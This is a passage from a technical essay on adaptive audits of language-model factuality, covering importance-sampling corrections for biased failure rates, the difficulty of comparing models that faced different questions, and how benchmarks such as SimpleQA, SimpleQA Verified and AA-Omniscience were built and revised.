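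HalluHunter also uses quotas as a safeguard. Each domain has five topics, and every round includes 200 questions on each topic, so finding a weakness in physics doesn't reduce the number of mathematics questions. The quotas guarantee coverage only of the listed topics, and the search can still narrow within a topic.

Adding new categories could take an audit beyond its original list. FACT-AUDIT's Appraiser found at least one hard category this way, and annotators rated the system's coverage highly, but they did not test what the feedback contributed. ProbeLLM can reach narrow subjects, since its results include a group of GPT-5.2 failures on hyperfine splitting, a specialised topic in spectroscopy. It is less clear whether its broad search, Macro, led there, because the seeds also came from academic benchmarks. In both systems, a language model proposes the new areas, and it may miss the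 same ones every time.

An auditor can also run the search from several starting sets. SEA's shift in topics is good evidence that different starting sets lead to different failures. It doesn't show that two short searches find more failures than one long search at the same total cost, because each short search has fewer steps to follow up its errors. The published HalluHunter results don't answer this question either, since the random selection used a fixed seed and the models' first-round coverage scores are almost identical.

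Comparing two independent searches would also give a rough estimate of what both had missed. If they find a and b failure modes, with c in common, an estimate of the total is

a × b / c.

If one search finds 10 modes, the other finds 12 and they share six, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The true total is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the most common modes, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

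More starting sets won't help if the source lacks the relevant facts. Wikidata has over 100 million items, but each of HalluHunter's graphs contains at most about 12,000 entities. *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* suggests combining Wikidata with other knowledge bases but doesn't test this. SEA could likewise use a source other than English Wikipedia. For example, *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* found that the topics in the UN climate panel's sixth assessment report closely matched the climate topics people ask about. Taking paragraphs from that report would probably cover users' topics better than starting from an existing climate benchmark.

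ProbeLLM can search the web, so it depends less on one store of facts, but its reference answers can be wrong if the pages it finds are wrong or the model misreads them. The form of the questions also limits all these systems. A triplet can supply the name of a country's capital but not an explanation of why the government moved it, and ProbeLLM also uses only questions with a definite answer. Users who ask a model for structured explanations will therefore get many statements that no such audit has tested.

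## What the failure rate of an adaptive audit means

An adaptive audit's search favours questions the model is likely to fail, so the audit's failure rate partly measures how well the search finds them. Even with no faulty test cases, little redundancy and broad coverage, the rate would not show how often the model makes errors in ordinary use.

### Finding failures and estimating a rate

An auditor may want to find many failures, perhaps to repair them, or to estimate how often the model fails on a stated population of questions, such as the ones users ask. These aims call for different questions. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system with a separate selection rule for each. To find failures, the system picks questions it predicts the target model will fail. To estimate the failure rate, it picks the question that would most reduce uncertainty in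 the estimate.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on two question sets, GSM8K (school mathematics) and StrategyQA (yes/no questions that require several facts). When questions were chosen at random, the model failed 7.0% of those from GSM8K and 17.3% of those from StrategyQA. When ProEval chose questions from the same sets, the failure rates were 30.0% and 48.0%. The model was the same, so the choice of questions explains the difference.

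*Active Testing* (2021) describes the same bias in machine learning generally. Testing a model where it is least certain will probably overestimate its errors, because those cases tend to be harder than average.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling corrects for this bias. The auditor asks some questions more often than they occur in the population, then weights each result to compensate.

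Write p(x) for the probability of question x in the population and q(x) for the probability that the audit asks it. The true failure rate is

R = Σ p(x) · fail(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

R = Σ q(x) · fail(x) · p(x)/q(x).

The auditor can therefore draw questions according to q, multiply each failure by the weight p(x)/q(x), and take the average. If a question is four times as likely under q as under p, a failure on it counts as a quarter of a failure. This works only if q gives every question the model might fail some chance of being drawn, because weighting can't make up for questions that have no chance.

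Suppose 90% of users' questions are easy, with a 5% failure rate, and 10% are hard, with a 50% failure rate. The true failure rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%. If an audit draws 80% hard questions, the observed failure rate will be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 50% = 41%.

In 1,000 questions, that audit records about 400 failures on hard questions and 10 on easy ones. The weight is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for a hard question and 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for an easy one. The weighted total is 400 × 0.125 + 10 × 4.5 = 95 failures in 1,000 questions, which matches the true rate of 9.5%.

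Weighting gives the right answer on average for any mix that includes both kinds of question, but some mixes give a more precise estimate than others:

| Share of hard questions | Failures in 1,000 questions | Unweighted rate | Average weighted estimate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55 | 5.45% | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% (random sample) | 95 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1.8 |
| 26% | 167 | 16.7% | 9.5% | 1.6 |
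| 80% | 410 | 41% | 9.5% | 2.8 |

The audit with 80% hard questions finds more than four times as many failures as a random sample but estimates the failure rate less precisely. It records only about ten failures on easy questions, and each has a weight of 4.5, so a chance difference of a few failures changes the estimate noticeably. The estimate is most precise with about 26% hard questions, so an auditor who wants both many failures and a precise rate has to compromise.

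### FACT-AUDIT's upper bound

Lin and colleagues use importance sampling to justify FACT-AUDIT. Their argument has five steps:

1. Factual knowledge follows a distribution p(x), and a function F(x) measures how badly the target model does on test case x. The audit should find the average, E_p[F(x)] = ∫ p(x)F(x)dx.
2. Drawing cases at random from p is inefficient. The error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of cases, and the many rare facts make matters worse.
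3. Importance sampling gives the same average from another distribution: E_p[F(x)] = E_q[F(x) · p(x)/q(x)]. It works best when q(x) is roughly proportional to p(x)F(x).
4. The feedback between the agents moves q towards that ideal.
5. Nobody can compute p or q in practice, but the audit samples where p(x)/q(x) is below 1. Dropping the weights can therefore only raise the result: E_q[F(x) · p(x)/q(x)] ≤ E_q[F(x)].

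"Adaptive Probing for Auditing the Factuality of Language Models" concludes that the unweighted average is an upper bound on the model's limitations. The paper estimates this bound, up to a constant, by averaging 1/s over all cases, where s is the grade from 1 to 10.

The identity in step 3 is correct if q reaches every case that matters. Step 4 is doubtful because FACT-AUDIT's failure rate fell over the iterations. But the argument for an upper bound fails at step 5 even if the feedback works.

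The probabilities in p and in q each add up to 1, so if p(x)/q(x) is below 1 for some cases, p must exceed q for others. If the audit sometimes draws those other cases, the inequality is no longer guaranteed. If it never draws them, the left side leaves out part of the population and no longer equals the true average.

Assuming that q reaches the whole population, the average weight is 1, and the gap between the two averages is

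E_q[F(x)] − E_p[F(x)] = −Cov_q(F(x), p(x)/q(x)).

The covariance, Cov_q, is negative when F tends to be high where the weight is low. The unweighted average is an upper bound exactly when this covariance is zero or negative. That will be the case if the audit oversamples the cases on which the model does worst. FACT-AUDIT tries to oversample these cases, but only evidence about the cases it drew can show whether it succeeded.

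In the earlier example, a search that drew 99% easy questions would break the bound. The weight for an easy question would be 0.9/0.99, or 0.91, so 99% of the questions would meet the condition in step 5. But the observed failure rate would be 5.45%, well below the true 9.5%.

FACT-AUDIT's own results point to the same problem. GPT-4o's failure rate nearly doubled when every case was a claim presented without evidence. Unless those claims were unusually hard, the 12.02% from the main experiment is not an upper bound on how often GPT-4o fails when it has to rely on memory.

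In their appendix, Lin and colleagues treat the probability density of each test case as uniform to reduce the problem of rare facts. If p and q are both uniform over the same cases, every weight is 1 and the unweighted average is a fair estimate, but the audit is then sampling at random and its feedback has no effect. If only p is uniform, the weights still depend on the unknown q. A uniform p also gives an obscure fact the same importance as one that thousands of people ask about, which may suit a test of knowledge but not an estimate of errors in ordinary use.

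Even a valid bound on the average of 1/s would not bound the headline failure rate, which is the share of cases graded 3 or below. For example, a model graded 4 on every case has an average 1/s of 0.25 and no failures, while a model graded 10 on 80% of cases and 1 on the rest has a similar average, 0.28, but a failure rate of 20%.

The published rate still describes the test set it came from. Any recorded failure that people confirm is a real error, however the audit found it. Lin and colleagues averaged their results over three runs, so another run would probably give a similar rate, though averaging does not remove a bias that all the runs share. Large gaps, such as the one between GPT-4o's 12% and Mistral-7B's 55%, probably reflect some real difference between the models, since both audits began with nearly the same seeds. Publishing separate rates for the seed cases would allow a fairer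 comparison. Users cannot infer from any of the published rates how often to expect a false answer.

### Ranking models that faced different questions

*Are We Testing Too Much?* notes that adaptive selection gives models different test paths, which makes the models harder to compare directly. It calls for complete logs of those paths.

A better model can have the higher failure rate in an adaptive audit if the search against it finds hard questions more effectively. Suppose model A has the error rates from the earlier example, 5% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. Model B is worse on both, with 10% and 60%, so its true failure rate is 15%. If 80% of the questions in A's audit are hard, compared with 40% in B's, the observed failure rates will be 41% for A and 30% for B.

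SEA's cross-tests, in which Song and colleagues had seven models answer the sets built for all seven, show how much this matters in practice. This table compares each model's accuracy on its own set with its average over all seven, and adds the other six models' average on that set:

| Model | Accuracy on its own set | Average over all seven sets | Other six models on its set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 62.1% | 62.3% |
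| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.0% | 60.0% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.1% | 59.4% | 49.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 53.7% | 56.5% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 53.7% | 56.2% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 51.7% | 64.5% |
| o1-mini | 41.8% | 42.7% | 57.2% |

When each model answers the questions from its own SEA search, GPT-4o-mini ties with GPT-4o for first place and DeepSeek-V3 comes sixth. When all the models answer the same questions, DeepSeek-V3 comes second and GPT-4o-mini sixth. Failure rates from separate searches are therefore a poor basis for ranking models.

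DeepSeek-V3's question set was the hardest overall. Five of the seven models had their lowest score on it, while the two GPT-4o models did very slightly worse on Llama's. DeepSeek-V3's low score on its own set therefore comes largely from questions that were hard for every model. (The caption to the published results wrongly equates higher accuracy with harder questions.)

A rough calculation can separate a set's general difficulty from any extra difficulty for the model it targets. It treats each score as the sum of one number for the model and one for the set, and fits those numbers to the 42 scores on other models' sets. The fitted numbers are then added to predict each model's score on its own set. GPT-4o scored 11.1 points below its prediction, DeepSeek-V3 4.7 points below and Qwen2.5 3.5 points below. The other four models scored within one point of their predictions.

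GPT-4o's result needs checking, because the published correlations are also odd. Song and colleagues measured how closely two models' results matched on the same questions. The correlation between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o was 0.917 on GPT-4o's question set but 0.423 on GPT-4o-mini's. All other correlations between different models fell between 0.369 and 0.576.

Song and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini may have been distilled from GPT-4o, meaning trained to imitate it. But a model trained that way should resemble GPT-4o on both sets. Another possibility is that the search labelled GPT-4o ran on GPT-4o-mini. That would explain the very high correlation, GPT-4o's unusually large penalty, and why the accuracy of each of the other five models differed by no more than one point between the two sets. Nothing published confirms such a mix-up, but running GPT-4o again on its own set would test it.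 Without GPT-4o, the average penalty is only about 1.4 points.

### Whether a test set penalises the model it targets

Earlier research on language understanding found larger penalties. If two models each fail a different 20% of questions, then on a test set made only of the first model's failures, the first model will score 0% and the second 100%. SEA's penalty should be milder because SEA counts every question it asks, including those the model gets right.

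In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a filter that removes easy examples from existing test sets. The filter trains simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of each example, then discards the examples that those classifiers usually get right. They ran it with 18 models, which they call adversaries, on four datasets.

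Stronger adversaries left harder questions for every model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%. But filtering lowered scores especially for models that shared a base with the adversary. Nearly all of them dropped several places in the ranking, and none rose.

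The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of adversary. Phang and colleagues suggest that the filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining questions may be so hard that most models are close to guessing, in which case a few lucky answers can change the order. Stronger adversaries also selected examples on which human annotators disagreed more, so some of the difficulty may come from ambiguous or wrong labels.

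Phang and colleagues have less evidence about questions that people write to fool a model. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, where writers tried to fool RoBERTa-large, most models scored at about chance and RoBERTa-large scored well below it. They tested only two of the models that such datasets were written to fool, and they decline to draw a strong conclusion.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue more broadly that such test sets guarantee poor scores for current models but obscure the abilities that a benchmark should measure. A set full of one model's mistakes may overrepresent that model's particular weaknesses.

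Supporters of the method reply that auditors should use more and better models. *Dynabench* (2021), which presents a platform for collecting such questions, recommends the best available models, preferably with varied expertise, because the resulting data will probably be useful for future models too. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports using a group of models in its second and third rounds and suggests more varied groups. Phang and colleagues agree that a varied group might spread the penalty more evenly, but it would cost more and would not fix the ambiguous labels. They also advise against using the adversary's score to measure how hard a set is.

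How much the penalty matters depends on the purpose of the audit. A developer looking for weaknesses in one model wants questions that are especially hard for it. The penalty is a problem when someone uses those questions to compare the model with others, or treats its score as an average.

### Estimating a rate from an adaptive audit

The simplest remedy is to keep a random sample separate from the search. An auditor with 1,000 questions could draw 300 at random from a stated population and use the other 700 for the search. If the true failure rate were 9.5%, the random sample would estimate it with a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points.

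HalluHunter already has such a sample in its seed round. The failure rate there estimates how often the audit would record a failure for facts in that knowledge graph, while the rate in later rounds describes only the questions the search selected.

An auditor can also use the adaptive results themselves if the system records the probability of every draw. Active testing, a set of methods for estimating a model's average error from few labelled examples, works this way. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, draw test cases from a fixed pool without repeats and give the m-th case the weight

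v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1).

N is the size of the pool, M is the number of cases the auditor can test, and q_m is the probability with which the method drew case m. If every remaining case was equally likely to be drawn, the weight is 1. If the pool has 10,000 cases and the auditor can test 100, a first case that was ten times as likely to be drawn as under random selection gets a weight of about 0.11.

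The method uses a second, often smaller, model to predict where the target model will do badly, and draws more cases from there. In tests of Llama 2 models on text classification, it reduced the median estimation error by 32% compared with random sampling. It did badly in one setting on a dataset of film-review sentences, and Berrada and colleagues traced this to a large number of wrong labels. A factuality audit with wrong reference answers would run the same risk, because weighting corrects for how the questions were chosen but not for errors in marking.

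A variant could make better use of human checks by having a language model judge every response while people check a sample. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) use a cheap predictor to label the whole pool and get accurate labels for only a few cases. The accurate labels correct the predictor's errors, so a poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the setting for how much to rely on the predictor is fixed. They tested the method on images and tabular data, not on language models.

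Weighting can also do worse than random sampling when the budget is small. In Huang, Zeng and colleagues' experiments, with labels for 1% of a set of law questions, random sampling's estimate of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate was off by 6.3 points on average, while four weighted methods were off by 7.2 to 12.7 points. ProEval's best version was off by only 0.6 points, but it used other models' results on the same questions, which wouldn't exist for questions newly written for an audit. Results from unsuitable models could increase ProEval's error up to a hundredfold.

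Rare failures are a particular problem for importance sampling. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that importance-sampling estimates fell far below the true count where the sampling had the least coverage, or far above it when one rare failure appeared. The same would happen in the earlier example if only one in 1,000 of the audit's questions were hard. Each hard question would have a weight of 100, so a single failure in a sample of 1,000 would raise the estimate by 10 percentage points. But about 37% of such samples would contain no hard questions and would give an estimate of around 4.5%.

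None of the four main systems could apply these weights without changes. SEA cannot select paragraphs outside its retrieved matches, and ProbeLLM's formula picks one option deterministically. HalluHunter could calculate its probabilities, but the questions it draws after errors come from narrow pools. In FACT-AUDIT, nobody knows how likely GPT-4o was to write a particular claim.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues give every remaining case a small chance of selection by mixing in some uniform random draws. SEA and HalluHunter could do the same. For FACT-AUDIT and ProbeLLM, the auditor could first generate a large pool of questions and then search within it. The weighted estimate would apply to that pool, which might still differ from the questions people ask.

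The auditor also needs a margin of error that allows for adaptive selection. Berrada and colleagues estimate one from a single run, but their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) combines predictions with a bias correction so that its interval for a fixed question bank stays valid even if the predictive model is wrong. An auditor who checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look convincing needs a stronger guarantee. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) develops intervals that stay valid whenever the auditor stops.

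### Comparing models and confirming weaknesses

To compare two models fairly, an auditor can pool the question sets from several searches and leave out those that targeted either model. Neither model is then directly penalized by a search for its own errors, though the scores still measure accuracy on difficult questions rather than ordinary ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored 4.1 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 when each was tested on questions from its own SEA search. On the five sets from searches that targeted other models, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 63.4% and Llama 62.0%.

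Another approach keeps the questions different but puts the models on a common scale. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses "anchor" questions whose difficulty is already known from a panel of models. In its statistical model, the probability of a correct answer depends on the gap between the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty β:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(β − θ)).

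Two models can both fail 50% of their questions and still differ in ability. If one was asked questions at difficulty 2 and the other at difficulty 0, their abilities are 2 and 0. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) likewise chooses questions to suit each model and reports an ability instead of a failure rate.

These methods assume that a single number captures a model's ability. That is a reasonable simplification for ranking models, but adaptive audits are meant to find exceptions to it. A model that is generally strong but weak on prime factors would still get a good ability score, which would not reveal the weakness.

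The auditor should calculate a weakness's failure rate from the new questions that confirm it, because areas selected for their high failure rates tend to look worse than they are. Suppose a model fails 20% of questions on every one of 100 relations, and the auditor asks ten questions about each. By chance, about three relations will show a failure rate of 50% or more. On new questions, the rate for those three should fall back to about 20%, whereas the rate for a real weakness would stay high.

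The auditor should choose the new questions at random from the suspected area and decide beforehand how many to ask. The target model's failure rate on them is then a fair estimate for that area. Asking other models the same questions would show whether the weakness is specific to the target model or the area is hard for all of them.

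## How adaptive test sets differ from fixed, human-curated and synthetic ones

A fixed test set gives every model the same questions, which avoids ranking models that faced different ones. Both people and language models can write either fixed or adaptive sets. People wrote the questions in Pinocchio and language models wrote the texts in LLMFake, and both sets are fixed. Dynabench and SEA both adapt to a model's answers, but people write the questions on Dynabench and GPT-4o writes them in SEA.

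Many fixed sets are also hard partly because their builders tried candidate questions on a few earlier models, favoured the ones those models got wrong, and then froze the list.

### Pinocchio and LLMFake

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know about Facts?*, built Pinocchio from ten existing fact-checking datasets. These include FEVER, whose annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia articles, and a collection of online claims that journalists had checked. Ten undergraduates turned the claims into 20,713 questions, each labeled Yes, No or Not Sure Enough. Two of the researchers checked 210 questions and found 92.4% correctly labeled.

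The third answer, "not enough information", is a problem for a test of memory. In the original datasets, it usually describes the evidence that came with a claim. Pinocchio's questions come without evidence, so a model that has learned elsewhere whether the claim is true could answer correctly and be marked wrong. About 17% of the questions have this label, though the students may have corrected some of them.

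One of Pinocchio's seven groups of questions comes from claims designed to trip up language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher on this group than on any other (67.4%, against 53.6% for the next best), partly because the group has no "Not Sure Enough" cases, which makes guessing easier. Still, questions that one generation of models got wrong may be no harder than average for the next.

Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, built LLMFake to test how well people and programs recognise misinformation written by a language model. For three of their seven methods, ChatGPT produced 100 texts per method from only a short instruction, such as to write a piece of news. For the other four, ChatGPT or an open model paraphrased, rewrote, expanded or altered text from existing human-written datasets, which means that much of LLMFake's content originally came from people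 even though models wrote the final text.

Every item in LLMFake is labelled false, so a model that called everything false would score 100%. An auditor would have to add true stories to test whether a model can tell the difference. The label on the invented news also assumes that a story ChatGPT writes without a source will contain something untrue. That assumption is usually correct, but people can't confirm it by reading the stories. Chen and Shu's ten evaluators recognised only 9.6% of them as false.

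### SimpleQA: selected on errors, then frozen

SimpleQA is harder to classify. One person wrote each question and its reference answer, and a second person answered the question without seeing the reference answer. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites.

The rule that at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, had to be wrong is milder than it sounds. If the models answer a question correctly with probability p each time, and the four responses are independent, the chance that the question passes is

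1 − p⁴.

The filter mostly removes questions that are very easy for GPT-4. A question that the models get right half the time has a 94% chance of passing the filter. The chance falls to 34% for a question they get right 90% of the time, and to about 4% for one they get right 99% of the time.

The models' responses shaped the list only until Wei and colleagues froze it, so SimpleQA is a fixed set with an adaptive history.

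That history could make the questions unfairly hard for OpenAI's own models. To check this, Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%, so the questions were hard for Claude too. But Claude declined to answer 35% of them. Among the questions each model attempted, Claude was right 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38.0%. These results rule out a large penalty for GPT-4o but not a modest one.

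### What SimpleQA Verified removed

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000. Most of the questions they removed were not wrong:

| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
|---|---|
| Same source page as another question | 1,231 |
| Very similar to another question | 431 |
| Publisher of a source page restricts use by AI developers | 809 |
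| Too many questions with the same topic or type of answer | 637 |
| Ambiguity or conflicting sources | 145 |
| Too easy for leading models | 73 |

The first row overstates the repetition, since two questions from one page can test different facts. The second row is better evidence. SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, which is 2.8% of the set. A developer whose model learned those dates could gain up to 2.8 percentage points without improving on anything else. This repetition occurred even though people wrote the questions. Haas and colleagues suspect that the similar questions often came from the same person, and they blame misaligned incentives.

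The 145 questions with conflicting sources or ambiguity are 11.9% of the 1,218 that Haas and colleagues examined at that stage. Wei and colleagues had estimated that about 3% of questions were faulty. They had a third person answer 1,000 questions, found 56 apparent mistakes, and traced 28 to real faults in the questions or reference answers. The other 28 were errors by the automatic judge or the third person.

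Selection explains some of the gap between 3% and 11.9%. Where several questions were alike, Haas and colleagues preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. All three models are very likely to be marked wrong on a question whose reference answer is wrong, so the procedure would have kept faulty questions for the same reason that an adaptive search finds them. But selection can't explain the whole gap, because an error rate of 3% would mean about 130 faulty questions in all of SimpleQA, and Haas and colleagues removed 145 from little more than a quarter of it. They probably also applied a stricter standard. The third person would have found a conflict between sources only if they happened to consult the source that disagreed.

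These corrections changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those attempted. The score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 after Haas and colleagues dealt with conflicting sources and gave numerical answers an acceptable range, then fell to 55.6 when they removed the easy questions. The final score is close to the 55.1 on the original SimpleQA because the two changes largely offset each other.

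They didn't cancel out for every model. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4 scored 4.0 points lower, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.4 points lower. OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.7 to 2.9 points higher. GPT-4o was one of the three models whose errors guided the selection, and the two Claude models are successors to another of the three, so these drops look like the penalty that Phang and colleagues found in filtered test sets. The evidence isn't conclusive, because only four of the thirteen changes were statistically significant and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained slightly despite its relation to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

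Other fixed sets were also built with feedback from models. For their memory test, Cheng and colleagues started from questions that reflected the interests of many users and kept those that remained hard for models. Artificial Analysis tried each of AA-Omniscience's questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the set was hard enough. Because of that feedback, AA-Omniscience isn't purely synthetic by the strict definition, even though a machine wrote it.

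### Four near relatives of the automated audit

In human-led adaptive testing, a language model suggests test cases and a person decides which to pursue. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg introduced one such system, AdaTest, in 2022. The person keeps useful suggestions and sorts them by topic, and the system then suggests more cases like the ones that caused failures. Experts found about five times as many bugs per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier method in which people write tests from templates. AdaTest++, a 2023 extension, gave people more ways to steer the suggestions with their own hypotheses about where the tested model would fail.

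The AdaTest result is strong evidence that the combination works faster than templates, but the experts were not looking for factual errors. The gain would probably be smaller in a factuality audit, because checking when a municipality was established requires finding a source, while a person can see at a glance that a model has misread the tone of a sentence.

On Dynabench, people write the questions and see the model's response immediately. They can try another angle if the model answers correctly, and other people check the questions it gets wrong. Human writers can use knowledge that no store of triplets contains, but each question takes time to write, and each writer has favourite subjects, as the Colombian municipalities suggest.

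Refreshed benchmarks change without feedback from a target model. According to *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models*, RealTimeQA publishes new questions and evaluates systems every week, while FreshQA tests whether models know current information. All models can be tested on the same questions at a given time, so comparisons within one edition are fair. A drop in score between editions is harder to interpret, because the new questions may be more difficult.

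Adaptive selection from a fixed bank changes which questions a model sees, but nobody writes new ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* is an example. Its aim is nearly the opposite of a search for failures. In the statistical model from the last section, where ability and difficulty determine the probability P of a correct answer, the information that one question gives about ability is

P(1 − P).

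A question's information about a model's ability is highest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. It drops to 0.09 when the model has only a 10% chance. The best questions for finding failures are therefore poor for measuring ability. People can check every answer in a question bank before the test begins, but a test drawn from the bank can't reveal errors on facts that the bank doesn't contain.

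The examples so far fit together like this:

| Example | Who writes the questions | Fixed or adaptive | Role of model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | People | Fixed | One group of claims aimed to trip up models |
| LLMFake | Models, partly from human text | Fixed | None |
| SimpleQA | People | Fixed after collection | Filtered the questions |
| AA-Omniscience | A model | Fixed within each version | Filtered the questions |
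| RealTimeQA | Its organisers | Refreshed weekly | None |
| Fluid benchmarking | Whoever wrote the bank | Adaptive selection | Guide the choice from the bank |
| Dynabench | People | Adaptive during collection | Guide the writers |
| AdaTest | A model and a person | Adaptive | Guide both |
| FACT-AUDIT, HalluHunter, SEA, ProbeLLM | Programs and models | Adaptive | Guide the search |

### Cost, reliability and repeatability

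Adaptive audits are cheap to run, but somebody has to check the answers again for every target model. Lin and colleagues' thirteen FACT-AUDIT runs cost roughly $325, at about $25 a model, and produced 13,470 test cases, including about 4,900 recorded failures. If a person needed five minutes to check each failure, checking them all would take about 410 hours. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 questions no matter how many models are tested, and a person working at the same speed could check all of them once in 83 hours.

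For an auditor with only one model to test, an adaptive test set can take less human work than a curated one. GPT-4o's FACT-AUDIT run recorded 119 failures, which a person could check in about ten hours, while people must write and verify every question in a curated set before anyone can use it. Machine-written fixed sets take an intermediate amount of human work. For example, Artificial Analysis uses an agent to write and revise the questions, and people only review them.

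The evidence doesn't support a simple ranking of these test sets by reliability. Checks found faults in about 3% of SimpleQA's questions and wrong labels on 8% of Pinocchio's. In adaptive systems, reviewers rejected about 6% of ProbeLLM's reference answers and 10% of FACT-AUDIT's. These checks used different standards, and SimpleQA's figure quadrupled when Haas and colleagues applied another standard to a subset.

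The more dependable advantage of a fixed set is that corrections accumulate. Haas and colleagues could repair SimpleQA ten months after its release because people were still using the same questions. An auditor who discards the test cases after each adaptive run also loses any corrections made to them.

Fixed sets are also easier to repeat. Artificial Analysis ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and reports a standard deviation below 0.005 in the overall index. The index runs from −100 to 100, and changing just one of 6,000 answers would move it by more than 0.005. The figure must therefore refer to a scale from −1 to 1, which makes it half a point on the index. Adaptive runs have more sources of variation. In ProbeLLM, for example, GPT-5.2's failure rate could double when a different model wrote the questions.

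Asking models the same questions makes comparisons between them more precise as well as fairer. Suppose two models each get about half of their questions right. If each answers its own random sample of 1,000, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 4.4 percentage points. If both answer the same 1,000, and one is right and the other wrong on 20% of them, the margin is about 2.8 points. Questions that both get right or both get wrong add no uncertainty to the difference.

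### Whether adaptive questions avoid contamination

One argument for adaptive audits is that a model can almost never have memorised the exact wording of questions that didn't exist before the test, although Margalit and colleagues found different models writing some identical questions. A model can still have memorised the facts being tested. SEA takes its facts from Wikipedia, which is also a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, so a new SEA question and an old SimpleQA question may test recall of the same sentence.

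This is not in itself a fault in a test of memory. Leakage matters when a model has trained on a test question and gets it right without having become more reliable on similar facts. Rewording the question often won't reveal this. A model that learned "Abuja" from a leaked question about Nigeria's capital will probably give the same answer to a paraphrase. Pinocchio has this weakness because the students changed the form of claims that had been public for years.

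Testing different facts offers better protection against leaked questions. HalluHunter can choose from more than 500,000 triplets in each domain, so a developer who trained on a few thousand leaked questions would cover only a small part of the questions that could appear in the next audit. This protection comes from the number of triplets, not from the target model's feedback, so a purely synthetic or random selection from the same triplets would offer it too.

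Questions about events that happened after a model's training ended avoid exposure, but they don't test how well the model learned its training data. Without web access, the model can't know the answers, so a wrong answer is evidence only of how old its training data is or how readily it guesses.

Once an auditor publishes an adaptive test set, developers can train on it, just as they can train on SimpleQA. Keeping the questions private helps, but an auditor who tests a model through its developer's servers still sends the developer every question.

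Artificial Analysis can look for leakage in AA-Omniscience by comparing models' scores on public and private questions. For version 1.1, released in October 2026, it removed the 600 original questions that it had published, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains. The new version again has public and private questions. Across 86 models at launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a correlation of 0.991 between scores on the two parts, with an average difference of 0.2 points. These figures show that the two parts were about equally hard at launch, though not that the models are free of contamination. If a later model does much better on the public part, leakage is the likely reason.

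An adaptive auditor could do the same by randomly splitting the confirmed failures in half, then publishing one half and withholding the other. The split has to be random within each failure mode, because otherwise one half might be harder than the other from the start.

### What common questions show about guessing

AA-Omniscience also shows why a common set remains useful even when adaptive audits are available. The model answers without tools, and the instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. The "hallucination rate" is then the share of questions it answered wrongly among all those it didn't get fully right:

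hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

On version 1.1, the hallucination rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but an overall score of only 46. The overall score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was therefore around 69%, since it answered the other 32% of questions either wrongly or not at all.

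The same arithmetic for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the best overall score at 54, gives about 59% correct and just under 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 knew more of the answers, and Carbon was much more likely to hold back when it didn't know. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer is worth one point and a wrong answer costs λ points, the two models come out equal when

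59 − 5λ ≈ 68 − 22λ,

or at a λ of about 0.5. Carbon is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

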